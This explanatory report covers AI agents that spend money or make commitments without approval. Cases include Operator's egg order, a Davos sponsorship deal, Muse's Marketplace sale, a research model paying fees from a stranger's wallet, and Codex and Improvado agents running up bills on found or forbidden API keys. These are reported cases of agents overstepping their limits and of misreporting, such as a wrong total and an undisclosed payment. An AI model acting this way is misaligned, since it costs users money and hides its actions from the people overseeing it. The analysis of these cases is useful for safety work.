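# Unauthorized purchases and runaway spending by autonomous AI agents

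## How an AI agent comes to spend money

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions as well as write text. The tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a connection to another company's service. Some of these actions cost money, and the user or their employer pays, whether or not they expected the charge.

An unauthorized purchase is a purchase or binding commitment that the user neither asked for nor approved. In an early example, cited by AARP, the American organisation for older people, in its advice on agents, OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs in February 2025. Runaway spending is the growth of usage charges when an agent keeps working and nothing stops it. Both begin with the same mechanism.

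### The agent loop

*Building effective agents*, an early guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says agents are typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, a text containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final reply or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests an action, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply.

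The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software package for building agents, illustrates this with a request to fix failing tests in a program. On the first pass the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the relevant files. On the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth it reports the fix without taking another action, so the loop ends.

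Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a basic loop in which the model stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, without a person having to declare the work finished. Developers can add a maximum number of passes or a spending cap. Anthropic considers a loop without these limits fine for a well-defined task but liable to run long on a request such as "improve this codebase". Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user.

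The cycle also does not treat actions that cost money differently from other actions. A click that opens a menu and a click that places an order both reach the software as tool calls, and the software performs both unless the model pauses first or a developer has built in a check.

### From Operator to the shopping agents of 2026

A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing, so it can shop on websites not designed for agents. Anthropic offered this ability to developers in October 2024, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. OpenAI brought it to consumers on January 23, 2025, with Operator, announced in *Introducing Operator* (2025). Operator used its own remote browser and was at first available only to US subscribers paying $200 a month.

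Operator was slow. When Platformer's reviewer, who lived in San Francisco, asked for help buying groceries, Operator searched for milk in Des Moines, Iowa. The reviewer then took over the browser, logged in and picked the usual shop. After fifteen minutes of work, the cart held six bananas, a 12-pack of seltzer and a package of raspberries.

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on July 17, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a command line, and was also available on cheaper subscriptions. In September 2025, OpenAI released Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation, alongside the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard it developed with the payments company Stripe. OpenAI later shifted towards merchants' own apps, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for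 AI-Powered Shopping* (2026).

In 2026 general-purpose models took over computer tasks that had needed a specialised model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March as its first general-purpose model with computer use built in. The model completed 75.0 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work on which OpenAI puts human performance at 72.4 percent. At launch, Operator's model had scored 38.1 percent on an earlier version of the test.

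Products for shoppers followed. In June, Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* that the card network supports agents that pay without human approval. Google began to offer purchases inside its Gemini app in Canada on November 4, and on November 13 OpenAI gave a limited group of American subscribers ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents pay by card. By then Meta's agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

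### Two routes to a bill

An agent can buy things through an online shop's checkout, using an account that the user has logged in to. Many shops keep a customer's card on file, so the agent doesn't need the card number. It fills the basket, chooses a delivery time and places the order.

A saved card also weakens one of OpenAI's safeguards for Operator. The agent hands the browser back to the user when a page requires a password or payment details. If the shop already has the card, this handover for payment does not happen, and the main remaining pause is Operator's request for approval before it places the order. Logins can also outlast a task. ChatGPT agent keeps cookies for as long as each website's policy allows, unless the user clears them, so a later task may start with the user already logged in. An agent with email access can commit its user without a checkout by agreeing to a price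 in writing.

On the metered route, the agent spends money simply by working, because the developer is charged by use and learns the total only afterward. Language models are metered in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. At its release, GPT-5.4 cost developers $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. One pass of the loop that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would therefore cost about 27 cents at the full rate. The same pass with GPT-5.4 Pro, at $30 and $180, would cost $3.18. These sums are small, but the prompt grows with each pass, and one request can set off many passes. Anthropic also warns developers that some of its automated workflows can start hundreds of agents, each with its own charges.

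The agent may also hold an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service at the key owner's expense. An agent with a command line and a key to a cloud provider can rent a server in a single step, and the charges continue after the agent has finished, until someone shuts the server down. Restrictions on one tool may not apply to another. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts what commands can reach, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

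The two routes differ most in when the price appears. A checkout page shows a total before any payment, so the user can accept or refuse a definite amount. Metered work has no such page. Anthropic's Agent SDK offers an optional dollar cap, but the cost of each model response is known only once the response has arrived. Spending can therefore exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop.

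### Where spending can stop

Suppose a user types, "Find me a replacement filter for the dehumidifier for under $40." The agent can use a shop account with a saved card. It finds a filter for $34, but delivery brings the total to $46 on the last page before the order. Five things can still prevent the purchase: the user's instruction, the model's trained tendency to ask first, an approval screen in the product, a limit on the account, and the card issuer or seller.

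The instruction rules out this purchase, since $46 is more than $40 and the user wrote "find", not "buy". But it is only text in the prompt, and it has no effect unless the model follows it. The instruction can also be lost during a long session. When a session nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. It advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. A short errand will rarely reach that limit, though an afternoon of comparing products might.

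If the model's next step is to place the order anyway, its training may still produce a confirmation step, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. OpenAI wrote at Operator's launch that the agent "should ask for approval" before submitting an order, and it trained ChatGPT agent to ask explicitly before a purchase. Such training makes the agent likely to ask but doesn't guarantee it. Developers who build on GPT-5.4 can also write their own confirmation policies to suit the risk they accept, so the same model might ask for approval at the $46 total in one company's app and place the order without asking in another's.

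An approval screen is more dependable, because ordinary software displays it and holds the payment until the user responds. ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and the user approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The shopper would see $46 and could refuse. But the screen covers only payments made through the wallet, and an agent with a browser logged in to the shop could buy the same filter there. An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. When a user or a rule blocks an action in Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Users can also choose to skip the prompts to save time. Anthropic recommends an "auto mode" for scheduled work so that the agent does not stop to ask for permission.

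A spending limit on the account applies even when no one is watching the agent. On October 21, 2026, Walmart announced separate profiles for agents within a customer's account. According to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, the customer will approve every purchase by default but can let an agent spend up to a set amount, and Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Walmart may ask for further approval even below the limit. Without that extra check, a $50 limit would let the $46 filter through, because the limit caps the loss but doesn't test whether the user wanted the item.

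The card issuer has little reason to intervene at this stage, because the card is valid, the shop is familiar and the sum is small. It can do more after the purchase. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that American Express has said it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error in purchases through specified agents. Visa's Forestell described to Ortutay and Sweet the awkward case in which the shopper's intent and the merchant's processing are both in order, but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Visa is changing the data it collects to prevent such cases. A seller can act earlier by refusing agents altogether, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse.

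Metered work offers fewer chances to stop the spending. An instruction can contain a limit, such as "stop after 5 tries", but the loop calls the model without requesting approval each time. An approval screen covers particular actions, not the tokens that the model uses to choose them. The card issuer may see only a single charge from a known supplier, weeks later. Control therefore depends heavily on whether the account's limit is a hard cap, at which the service refuses further paid requests, or a budget alert, which only sends a message.

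### Four problems that people confuse

If the agent orders the filter at $46 without asking, the purchase is unauthorized because the user never agreed to buy anything and the price is over the stated limit.

Suppose instead that the approval screen appears, the user approves the $46 purchase, and the filter turns out to fit a different dehumidifier. The user approved this purchase, but the agent chose the wrong item and the user did not notice. A second approval request would probably not have helped unless it showed which machines the filter fits.

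An agent can also spend far more than the user expected without exceeding its permission. The user might ask it to keep checking until the filter costs less than $40, forget about it, and find a month later that the checks have cost more than the dehumidifier. The user requested each check but never agreed to the total. Runaway spending often takes this form. A limit on the total or on the number of checks would have prevented it. Asking permission before each check is a poor remedy, because the user would have said yes every time.

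Fraud by an outsider is a separate subject because somebody intends the loss, whereas an unauthorized purchase or a runaway bill can happen without a wrongdoer. A fraudster may hide instructions in a web page to manipulate the agent, a technique known as prompt injection, or set up a false shop that asks for the card number. Bretton Auerbach, a technology founder, described the false-shop trick to CBS News. The two problems share one defence, explicit confirmation by the user, which OpenAI counts among the measures that reduce the harm from prompt injection.

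## The Operator egg purchase of February 2025

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without checking with him. He described the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). His column is the only first-hand account, but OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake.

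### From a price search to an order

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. The agent needed him to log in to his accounts so it could search grocery delivery services. He did so without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there, which allowed Operator to pay for orders as well as look up prices.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, but noticed that the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Four cartons would have met the minimum, at $23.96 before any delivery charge. Operator instead switched to Instacart, a grocery delivery company.

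Operator then went quiet as it clicked around the site, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart. He first worried about whether the agent would keep buying things and how he could stop it. Operator had placed the order in less than ten minutes, and a carton of eggs later arrived at his door.

Fowler pieced together the bill afterwards:

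| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| **Total** | **$31.43** |

The eggs made up only 42 percent of the total. The tip and the priority fee added $6 to what should have been the cheapest order available. Fowler does not say whether Operator chose them or Instacart's checkout had already filled them in. Operator declined at least one extra, an Instacart membership.

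After the purchase went through, Operator reported it in its own window but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees. That cannot be the whole explanation, because no combination of the six items adds up to $19.68. Either the screen showed a different amount from the final bill, or Operator misread or miscalculated something.

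The charge went to Fowler's card. He mentions no refund from OpenAI, Instacart or the card issuer.

### How far the case is confirmed

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the purchase as *Incident 1028* and dates it February 7, 2025, about two weeks after Operator's launch. The entry is based on one report, Fowler's column. NZ Herald reprinted the column and AARP later retold the story, but neither added an account from a second witness.

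The database also classifies the incident as an unintentional failure caused by a "lack of capability or robustness". An automated classifier chose those labels, so they are not evidence of what went wrong inside Operator.

Still, the case is stronger than most stories that begin with one user's complaint. Fowler had an alert from his card app, a message from Operator acknowledging the purchase, and the delivered eggs. OpenAI did not dispute his story, though it had an obvious interest in doing so if the story was wrong. No technical explanation of the cause from OpenAI appears to be public, nor does a full session log that would let others work it out.

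### OpenAI's rule and its reply

OpenAI tried in two ways to make Operator follow its launch rule of asking before it submitted an order. First, according to *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to ask the user before finalising tasks with effects outside the browser, so that the user could check its work.

The second was a written instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with each user's request. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, extracted a copy, and the software developer Simon Willison published parts of it on January 26, 2025. According to Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the prompt instructed Operator to seek final confirmation before the last step of any such task, with "submitting purchases" as the first example, but not to ask before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate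 steps. Operator could therefore put the eggs in Fowler's cart without asking, but it needed his approval to place the order.

Operator usually asked for approval before making a purchase. When Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz used it to have ice cream delivered, she had to provide her payment information and approve the purchase, according to Futurism's *OpenAI's AI Agent Has to Be Monitored Nonstop*. The newsletter thezvi also described Operator as often asking for verification, sometimes several times.

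When Fowler told OpenAI about the eggs, the company replied that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had already begun to introduce stricter confirmation requirements. It also promised to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other missed confirmations. In the company's tests before launch, Operator had asked for confirmation in only 92 percent of the cases that called for it, so OpenAI had reason to expect some misses.

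### Why Operator might have bought the eggs

Operator may have taken the request as an instruction to buy. Fowler had asked for eggs he could "have delivered", given an address and logged in to the shops, as a customer would before buying. OpenAI and Instacart both advertised Operator for ordering groceries. OpenAI had suggested saving a prompt for "restocking groceries on Instacart", and Instacart's *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator* invited customers to delegate their shopping with a simple request.

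But Fowler had written "find", and when he allowed Operator to add more eggs, he said it was to check the price. A price search also requires an address when the price includes delivery. More importantly, ambiguity does not explain why Operator failed to ask, because its instructions required confirmation for every purchase, including one the user had plainly requested. OpenAI's promise to detect ambiguous situations suggests that it considered ambiguity a contributing problem in general, though the company did not say that ambiguity had caused this purchase.

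There is better evidence that Operator misread the screen at some point, because it got the total wrong. Fowler saw similar errors elsewhere in his tests. When he asked for a cheaper internet plan, Operator reported one for $13 a month, but the page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. OpenAI told him that it was working on the agent's "perception".

A misread price could explain why Operator chose Instacart. If it calculated a total of $19.68 during the search, Instacart would have looked cheaper than Mercato, which had a $20 minimum. But Fowler learned of the incorrect total only after the purchase, so it is unclear when Operator arrived at it. A wrong price would also not by itself lead Operator to place an order without permission.

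Operator may instead have mistaken Instacart's order button for an intermediate step, perhaps one that would reveal the final price. A tester at the software company Scrunch (2025) saw it stop for confirmation at a large red "Continue" button while searching for a car product, although pressing the button was harmless. The tester suspected that the button's design had caused the pause. If a button's appearance could trigger an unnecessary question, it could also have led Operator to skip a necessary one. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025), an independent study of web agents, records a task in which Operator meant to select a black blazer but selected a blue one. It noticed and corrected the mistake, but a grocery order is much harder to reverse than a colour filter. These cases make an accidental purchase plausible, but there is no direct evidence that Operator mistook the button on Instacart.

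Operator should have asked for confirmation before making the purchase, and it did not. This is the only failure that both Fowler and OpenAI describe, but it does not explain why the safeguard failed. The model may have misread the button, misunderstood the request, or recognised the purchase and not followed its training, and any of these would have looked the same to Fowler.

Because the card was saved, Operator did not have to hand control back to Fowler for payment, the step at which Metz could have stopped her purchase, but the saved card did not cause Operator to order the eggs. Fowler also mentions no spending limit on the account, though only a very low one would have blocked a $31 grocery order.

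### Where the order could have stopped

A purchase can be stopped at five points. The first is the user's instruction, which failed when Operator went beyond the search Fowler had requested. The model's trained tendency to ask for confirmation also failed, as OpenAI acknowledged. The rule in the system prompt was not an independent backup because it also depended on the model to follow it.

Operator seems to have had no approval screen that would have held an Instacart order if the model did not ask for confirmation. OpenAI's launch documents describe a model that asks, but no such screen. The closest safeguard was watch mode, which OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes as an automatic pause when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. If active, it would have stopped Operator when Fowler walked away, but OpenAI required it only on certain sites where mistakes could do more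 harm, such as email and financial services. Operator carried on in Fowler's absence, so watch mode was evidently not active on Instacart.

Fowler's absence should not have mattered, because an agent that asks before buying can wait for an answer. Much of Operator's appeal was that users could do other things while it worked. If he had stayed, he might have stopped the purchase, but only by noticing the checkout page and taking over in time.

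An approval screen would have let Fowler see the eggs and refuse them, if he looked carefully. A similar story from November 2026 shows how a user can miss an item. Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire received 72 eggs he had not requested, according to Ziua News' *Un agent AI s-a apucat să cumpere ouă, fără să-i ceară nimeni* (2026). But in the conversation Smith posted, the agent told him that he had reviewed the cart and ordered it. If so, the agent chose the wrong items but Smith approved the purchase, while Fowler never approved his.

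As far as Fowler's description shows, his shopping account had no spending limit either. OpenAI's launch documents mention no setting for capping what Operator could spend. A limit of zero would have suited his request best, because he only wanted prices. Logging out of the shops or removing the saved cards would have had much the same effect, but would have been less convenient.

Neither the card issuer nor the seller stopped the order. The issuer alerted Fowler to the purchase within minutes, but only after the payment. Instacart had little reason to refuse the order, since it was working with OpenAI to bring in orders through Operator.

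### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI did not say in its reply when the stricter confirmation requirements would take effect or how they would work, and the later changes to Operator are hard to connect to the egg purchase. *Analyzing OpenAI Operator* (Yotam, 2025) summarises Operator's release notes, but it is a secondhand account and a weak source for details. It lists a more precise safety monitor on February 12, which reduced the number of safety prompts users saw, and a one-click "Confirm" button on February 25. The button made it quicker to approve an action once Operator had asked, but nothing in the summary suggests that it forced Operator to ask.

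The clearest documented change came on May 23, 2025, when OpenAI replaced Operator's model with a version of o3, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had trained the new model further on when to confirm and when to refuse, and that the model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the company's test set. These requests still depended on the model's training. OpenAI kept watch mode for high-risk sites such as email, but did not announce a spending limit or a software lock on purchases with the new model.

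## Other reported cases of agents spending or agreeing deals without approval

Operator bought the eggs through a shop's checkout, using a card Fowler had saved. Other agents have agreed to prices by message, treating a request to arrange something as permission to commit their users to a deal. Others had no way to pay for what their work required and used an account or API key that nobody had given them for that purpose.

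### A speaking slot at Davos

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Then he went to bed. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation service from the startup Shortwave. The New York Times reported the case, and The Star carried the article as *AI agents* (2026).

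The agent searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them to try to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. After a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, it got the slot by agreeing to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. This went against Heyneman's original instructions, and he could not pay.

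The organisers responded by threatening to keep Heyneman out, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 ($4,600) to attend. CBS News gives the price of the slot as $30,000. The agent promised that amount and, in the organisers' view, Heyneman owed it, but he is not reported to have paid it. Even the €4,000 may not be a loss caused by the agent, because Heyneman might have had to pay to attend anyway.

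CBS News took the events from The New York Times, so the two reports amount to one account. It is fairly credible, because Heyneman gave his name and Andrew Lee, Shortwave's founder, spoke to both outlets without disputing the story. But neither outlet published Heyneman's prompt or the agent's messages to the businessman, so it is hard to judge how clearly Heyneman had ruled out a payment.

Lee's explanation depends on the prompt. He told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions, but he did not say which of Heyneman's instructions conflicted. Perhaps Heyneman asked for a speaking slot and told the agent not to spend money, and the only slot on offer came with a sponsorship. The agent could not then have followed both instructions, but it could have settled for coffee or left the offer open until morning. Conflicting instructions would therefore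 better explain the agent getting stuck than accepting the offer.

The deal involved no checkout, so no approval screen would have appeared and a card issuer would have had no charge to refuse. The businessman could have asked to speak to Heyneman before treating the deal as settled, but the article does not say whether he knew he was negotiating with software.

Lee told The New York Times that a user might let an agent "draft as many emails as it wants" but prevent it from sending one without checking first. Heyneman would then have woken to an unsent draft and owed nothing, but the agent could not have negotiated overnight because its first message would have been waiting for his approval. A narrower check could hold back only the messages that accept a price. But software would then have to recognise acceptance in ordinary prose, which is harder than recognising an order button, and people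 often reach agreement over several messages.

Some users accept the mistakes. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley who uses agents to pay parking tickets and text restaurants, told The New York Times that human employees make mistakes too. This argument is more persuasive for a parking ticket, where the city has already set the amount, than for a negotiation, where the agent helps decide it. Lee told CBS News that his company does not recommend using agents for shopping yet, because they are "fundamentally hard to trust". Neither outlet reports any change to Tasklet after the Davos deal.

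### A keyboard sale on Facebook Marketplace

Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in September 2026. Meta had launched Muse on September 8, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*. Meta's publicity described the agent messaging sellers to negotiate lower prices, but Robb was using it to sell. Screenshots he posted, cited in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, show that he had listed a Logitech keyboard for CA$15.

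Muse accepted an offer that Robb later called a "lowball price". It gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 that evening. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply: "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, so he left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account and only then told Robb about the sale.

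Robb published his complaint on September 27. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports Meta's first response, from David Singleton of the Muse team, who said he had contacted Robb to investigate. Singleton added that in similar reports Meta had "consistently" found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed this, saying Muse had not asked him about the sale until after the buyer arrived.

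Both men may have been right. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Robb later went through the records with Meta's team and added that, while setting up the agent, he had let it message Marketplace buyers automatically. Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself. He still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted a particular offer.

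Meta says Muse requests permission for sensitive actions, and Mint, an Indian business newspaper, gives sending messages and making purchases as examples. But people on a marketplace make deals by sending messages. The rule applies to sending, so once Robb had permanently approved that, it no longer required Muse to stop before sending a message that accepted a price. Meta also promotes Muse as a negotiator. Negotiating takes many messages, and a user who has to approve each one has a strong incentive to choose "Allow Always".

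The permission covers some of Muse's actions more clearly than others. Robb had supplied the address for buyers, so sharing it with one was close to what he had set up. Accepting the low offer is more doubtful, because a seller may want help answering questions but still want to choose the price. Permission to send messages can hardly include telling a buyer, without checking, that Robb was there.

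The buyer did not get the keyboard that night, so Robb lost no money on it, but he received a bad rating and a stranger came to his door. The two later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer returned and bought something else.

Most of the early coverage relied on Robb's screenshots, which, as Mint noted, did not show why Muse had treated the pickup as approved. The "Allow Always" detail is stronger evidence because it counts against Robb's own complaint. Meta said its check had found no breach of the applicable privacy rules. According to Robb, the company promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly. Muse also told him that it would not confirm another pickup without his clear approval, but this helps only if the model follows that rule in later conversations. Robb proposed that Meta label automatic replies "Sent By Muse" so that buyers would know when software was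 answering.

### Fees from someone else's test wallet

On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model spent from an account that belonged to neither OpenAI nor a user. OpenAI disclosed this in an incident report, which Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* and Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quote.

The model was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol in internal training. Its task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a public network for testing Ethereum software. Sepolia charges fees as Ethereum does, but in test tokens that have no market value.

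OpenAI had allowed the model to deploy contracts if it could not find suitable existing ones. But it had not given the model a wallet with tokens to pay the fee, or permission to spend from an account the model found for itself. The model could have reported that it had no way to pay. Instead, it looked for an account it could use, found one with enough tokens and deployed the contracts.

The model's recorded reasoning includes the question of whether using the funds was ethical. It then describes them as "effectively abandoned" and Sepolia tokens as "valueless", and concludes, "Fine." The tokens did have no market value, but the claim that they were abandoned was a guess. It was an odd guess because the model also believed that the account was automated, and such an account may well have an owner who expects the balance to remain there.

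Neither point bears on whether the model had permission. OpenAI made the same observation, writing that a model can substitute "its own judgment about likely harm" for the account holder's consent. The case does not show that the model would have taken real money, since it argued that the tokens were worthless and might have stopped if they had had value. But a limit that depends on the model's estimate of harm can fail when the estimate is wrong, and the account holder had no say in that estimate.

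The model's final response reported that the contracts were in place but did not mention that it had used a stranger's account or spent the balance to pay for them. Engadget describes this as hiding the act, but the passages that Engadget and Protos quote contain no plan to conceal anything. Although a final response is a summary and omits most steps, the model had stopped to consider whether this step was ethical, so it had more reason to report the payment than almost anything else it did.

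OpenAI has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access in cases like this one. It also checks all traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended, and the system alerts security staff if a model gets live access. These measures suit a training exercise that should have had no live internet access, but they would be little help with agents that need the internet to do their work, such as shopping agents and some coding agents.

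### A Codex session and a $453 bill

In July 2026, a coding agent on a developer's computer spent real money. The developer, who posts on OpenAI's forum as dev112 (2026), described the incident in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. He had split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex. They ran on a ChatGPT subscription, so he expected to pay nothing extra. He told each session to keep working until it finished its batch.

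One session wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's API, which charges by usage, separately from the subscription. The scripts took the API key from a configuration file for dev112's application. The file was in the project's top folder, a few levels above the folder where the session was running. The scripts also used a key for Google's Gemini models from the same file.

On July 19 the scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. Automatic top-ups charged dev112's card three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25. The scripts also incurred Google charges, so the full cost was more than $453, but he could not work out how much more because his application used the same Gemini key for its normal business. His OpenAI bill for July came to $812.47 although he had set a $600 limit, which evidently did not act as a hard cap.

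According to dev112, OpenAI's usage export shows the number of requests, the date and the use of a single key, which match his account. He also kept invoices and a transcript of the session, posted some of this evidence and offered to share more. The bill is well supported for a claim from a user who gives only a forum name.

The order of events is less certain. According to dev112, the session ran out of subscription quota and wrote the scripts "instead of stopping". But in the transcript lines he cites, code for the first script appears in lines 1 to 17 and a check that OpenAI's API was reachable appears at line 1096, while the message about the usage limit comes at the end, from line 4434. The session may have reached the limit more than once, or the file may not be in chronological order. Either way, Codex needs quota to write code, so it must have had some when it wrote the scripts.

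If the scripts did come first, the agent chose the paid route while it could still work on the subscription. This is plausible, because a script that calls an API is an ordinary way to process thousands of images. A key and a large batch of work would then have been enough for the agent to start spending. Whichever came first, nobody had approved the charges.

Codex stopped the session at the subscription limit and offered dev112 a choice between buying more credits and waiting until July 25. He chose neither. This check did not apply to the scripts, because they were separate programs that called the API directly. Another forum member proposed that Codex should ask for approval whenever it moves from subscription use to metered use, and that the approval should ideally cover spending up to a fixed sum for the task. Dev112 liked the fixed sum but pointed out that a prompt inside Codex would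 not stop a separate program with a key it could read. He thought the control had to apply to the key itself.

The separation also hid the spending. Codex's own request log contained no metered calls, and dev112 discovered them on OpenAI's billing page. The agent had written in a Korean progress message that it was waiting for API responses and would write the next script in the meantime. Someone watching closely could have noticed the API calls from this, but the message he quotes did not mention money, and he had set up the sessions to run without him.

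He acknowledged that he was partly responsible. His instructions banned the ChatGPT website but did not mention the metered API, which he never intended to use and didn't think to forbid. He had also left live keys within the agent's reach. He wrote that "transferring trust from one product to another was my part", because he had assumed that Codex would behave like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in his experience always stopped to ask before spending money or found a free alternative.

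Forum members disagreed about how much Codex was to blame. One thought the agent had treated access to a paid key as authority to spend. Another called the incident user error and compared dev112's keys to an unprotected treasure chest. Dev112 accepted responsibility for the setup but still wanted agents to stop and ask before changing methods if the change also affects who charges for the work. There is a good case for that, because the agent needed permission to read the project's files to do its job, and a file's owner may have put a key there for only one program to use.

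OpenAI's support staff confirmed that local scripts using an API key would incur separate charges, then closed the case without compensation, citing the terms of use. Google's support gave Dev112 the same answer. After he published the post, OpenAI staff apologised on the forum and said the support team had replied to his case. They closed the thread because internal teams were reviewing the issue. The thread does not mention a refund. Dev112 disabled and replaced the keys, and he now instructs the agent not to use metered APIs and to stop at a usage limit.

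### A key that the prompt had ruled out

Dev112 believes his new instruction would have prevented the charges. A similar instruction failed at Improvado, a marketing-data company that published an account of its loss. Improvado was testing its agents on customer-service tasks with τ-bench, a standard benchmark. The tests were supposed to run on a subscription the company already paid for, so someone had added a line to the system prompt telling the agent not to use a particular API key.

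One night, when an agent could not complete a run by the intended route, it rewrote the software that simulated the customers to run the same models through a key it was forbidden to use, which was in a local configuration file. By morning it had spent $1,768. Improvado puts the total for five benchmark runs at $4,167, or 94 percent of that month's spending on the key.

Improvado concludes that putting an instruction in a prompt doesn't enforce it. Its own case illustrates this well, but the account has weaknesses. The article promotes Improvado's software, which the company says keeps agents within enforced limits. It includes no log and doesn't identify the agent responsible. The exact sums are also uncertain, because 161 scripts shared the key and the company admits that tracing the spending took detective work. After the company removed the key from the file, daily spending fell from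 about $278 to under $2. That fits its explanation, although the removal could have cut off other scripts as well.

Improvado also calls the agent "obedient", but it followed one instruction at the expense of another. It had been told to finish the benchmark and to leave the key alone, and when it could not see how to do both, it used the key to finish the benchmark. Lee's explanation of the Davos deal describes much the same failure. In both cases, stopping to report the problem would have cost less.

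### What the agents had permission to do, and what they reported

| Case | What the person or company had approved | What the agent did beyond that | How they found out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos | An attempt to get a speaking slot | Agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 francs | Heyneman woke up to the deal | Heyneman paid nearly €4,000 to attend |
| Keyboard | Automatic messages to buyers | Accepted a low price and set a pickup | Muse told Robb after the buyer left | No payment, but a negative rating |
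| Test wallet | Deploying contracts, with no funds supplied | Paid fees from a stranger's account | The model's final response omitted it | Test tokens with no market value |
| Codex | Finishing a batch on a subscription | Used API keys from a configuration file | Dev112 saw the billing page | About $453, plus Google's charges |
| Improvado | Benchmark runs on a subscription | Used a key that the prompt forbade | Staff saw the bill | $1,768 in one night |

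All five agents were working on a task someone had given them, so a model could mistake each payment or promise for a step in the job. This makes the spending harder for a model to recognise than an errand nobody requested. Operator's instructions listed "submitting purchases" as something to confirm, and most people can tell when they are about to do that. The spending is less obvious when an agent accepts an offer in a chat, which looks like answering a message, or runs a script that calls a paid service, which looks like programming.

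The lack of consent is clearest at Improvado, where the agent used a key that the company had forbidden. Heyneman's instructions also ruled out what his agent agreed to, if The New York Times has described them correctly. Dev112 had neither allowed nor forbidden metered calls, and the agent could have asked him if it was unsure. Robb's case is the weakest example of an unauthorized commitment, because he had given Muse a standing permission and disagreed with Meta about what it covered.

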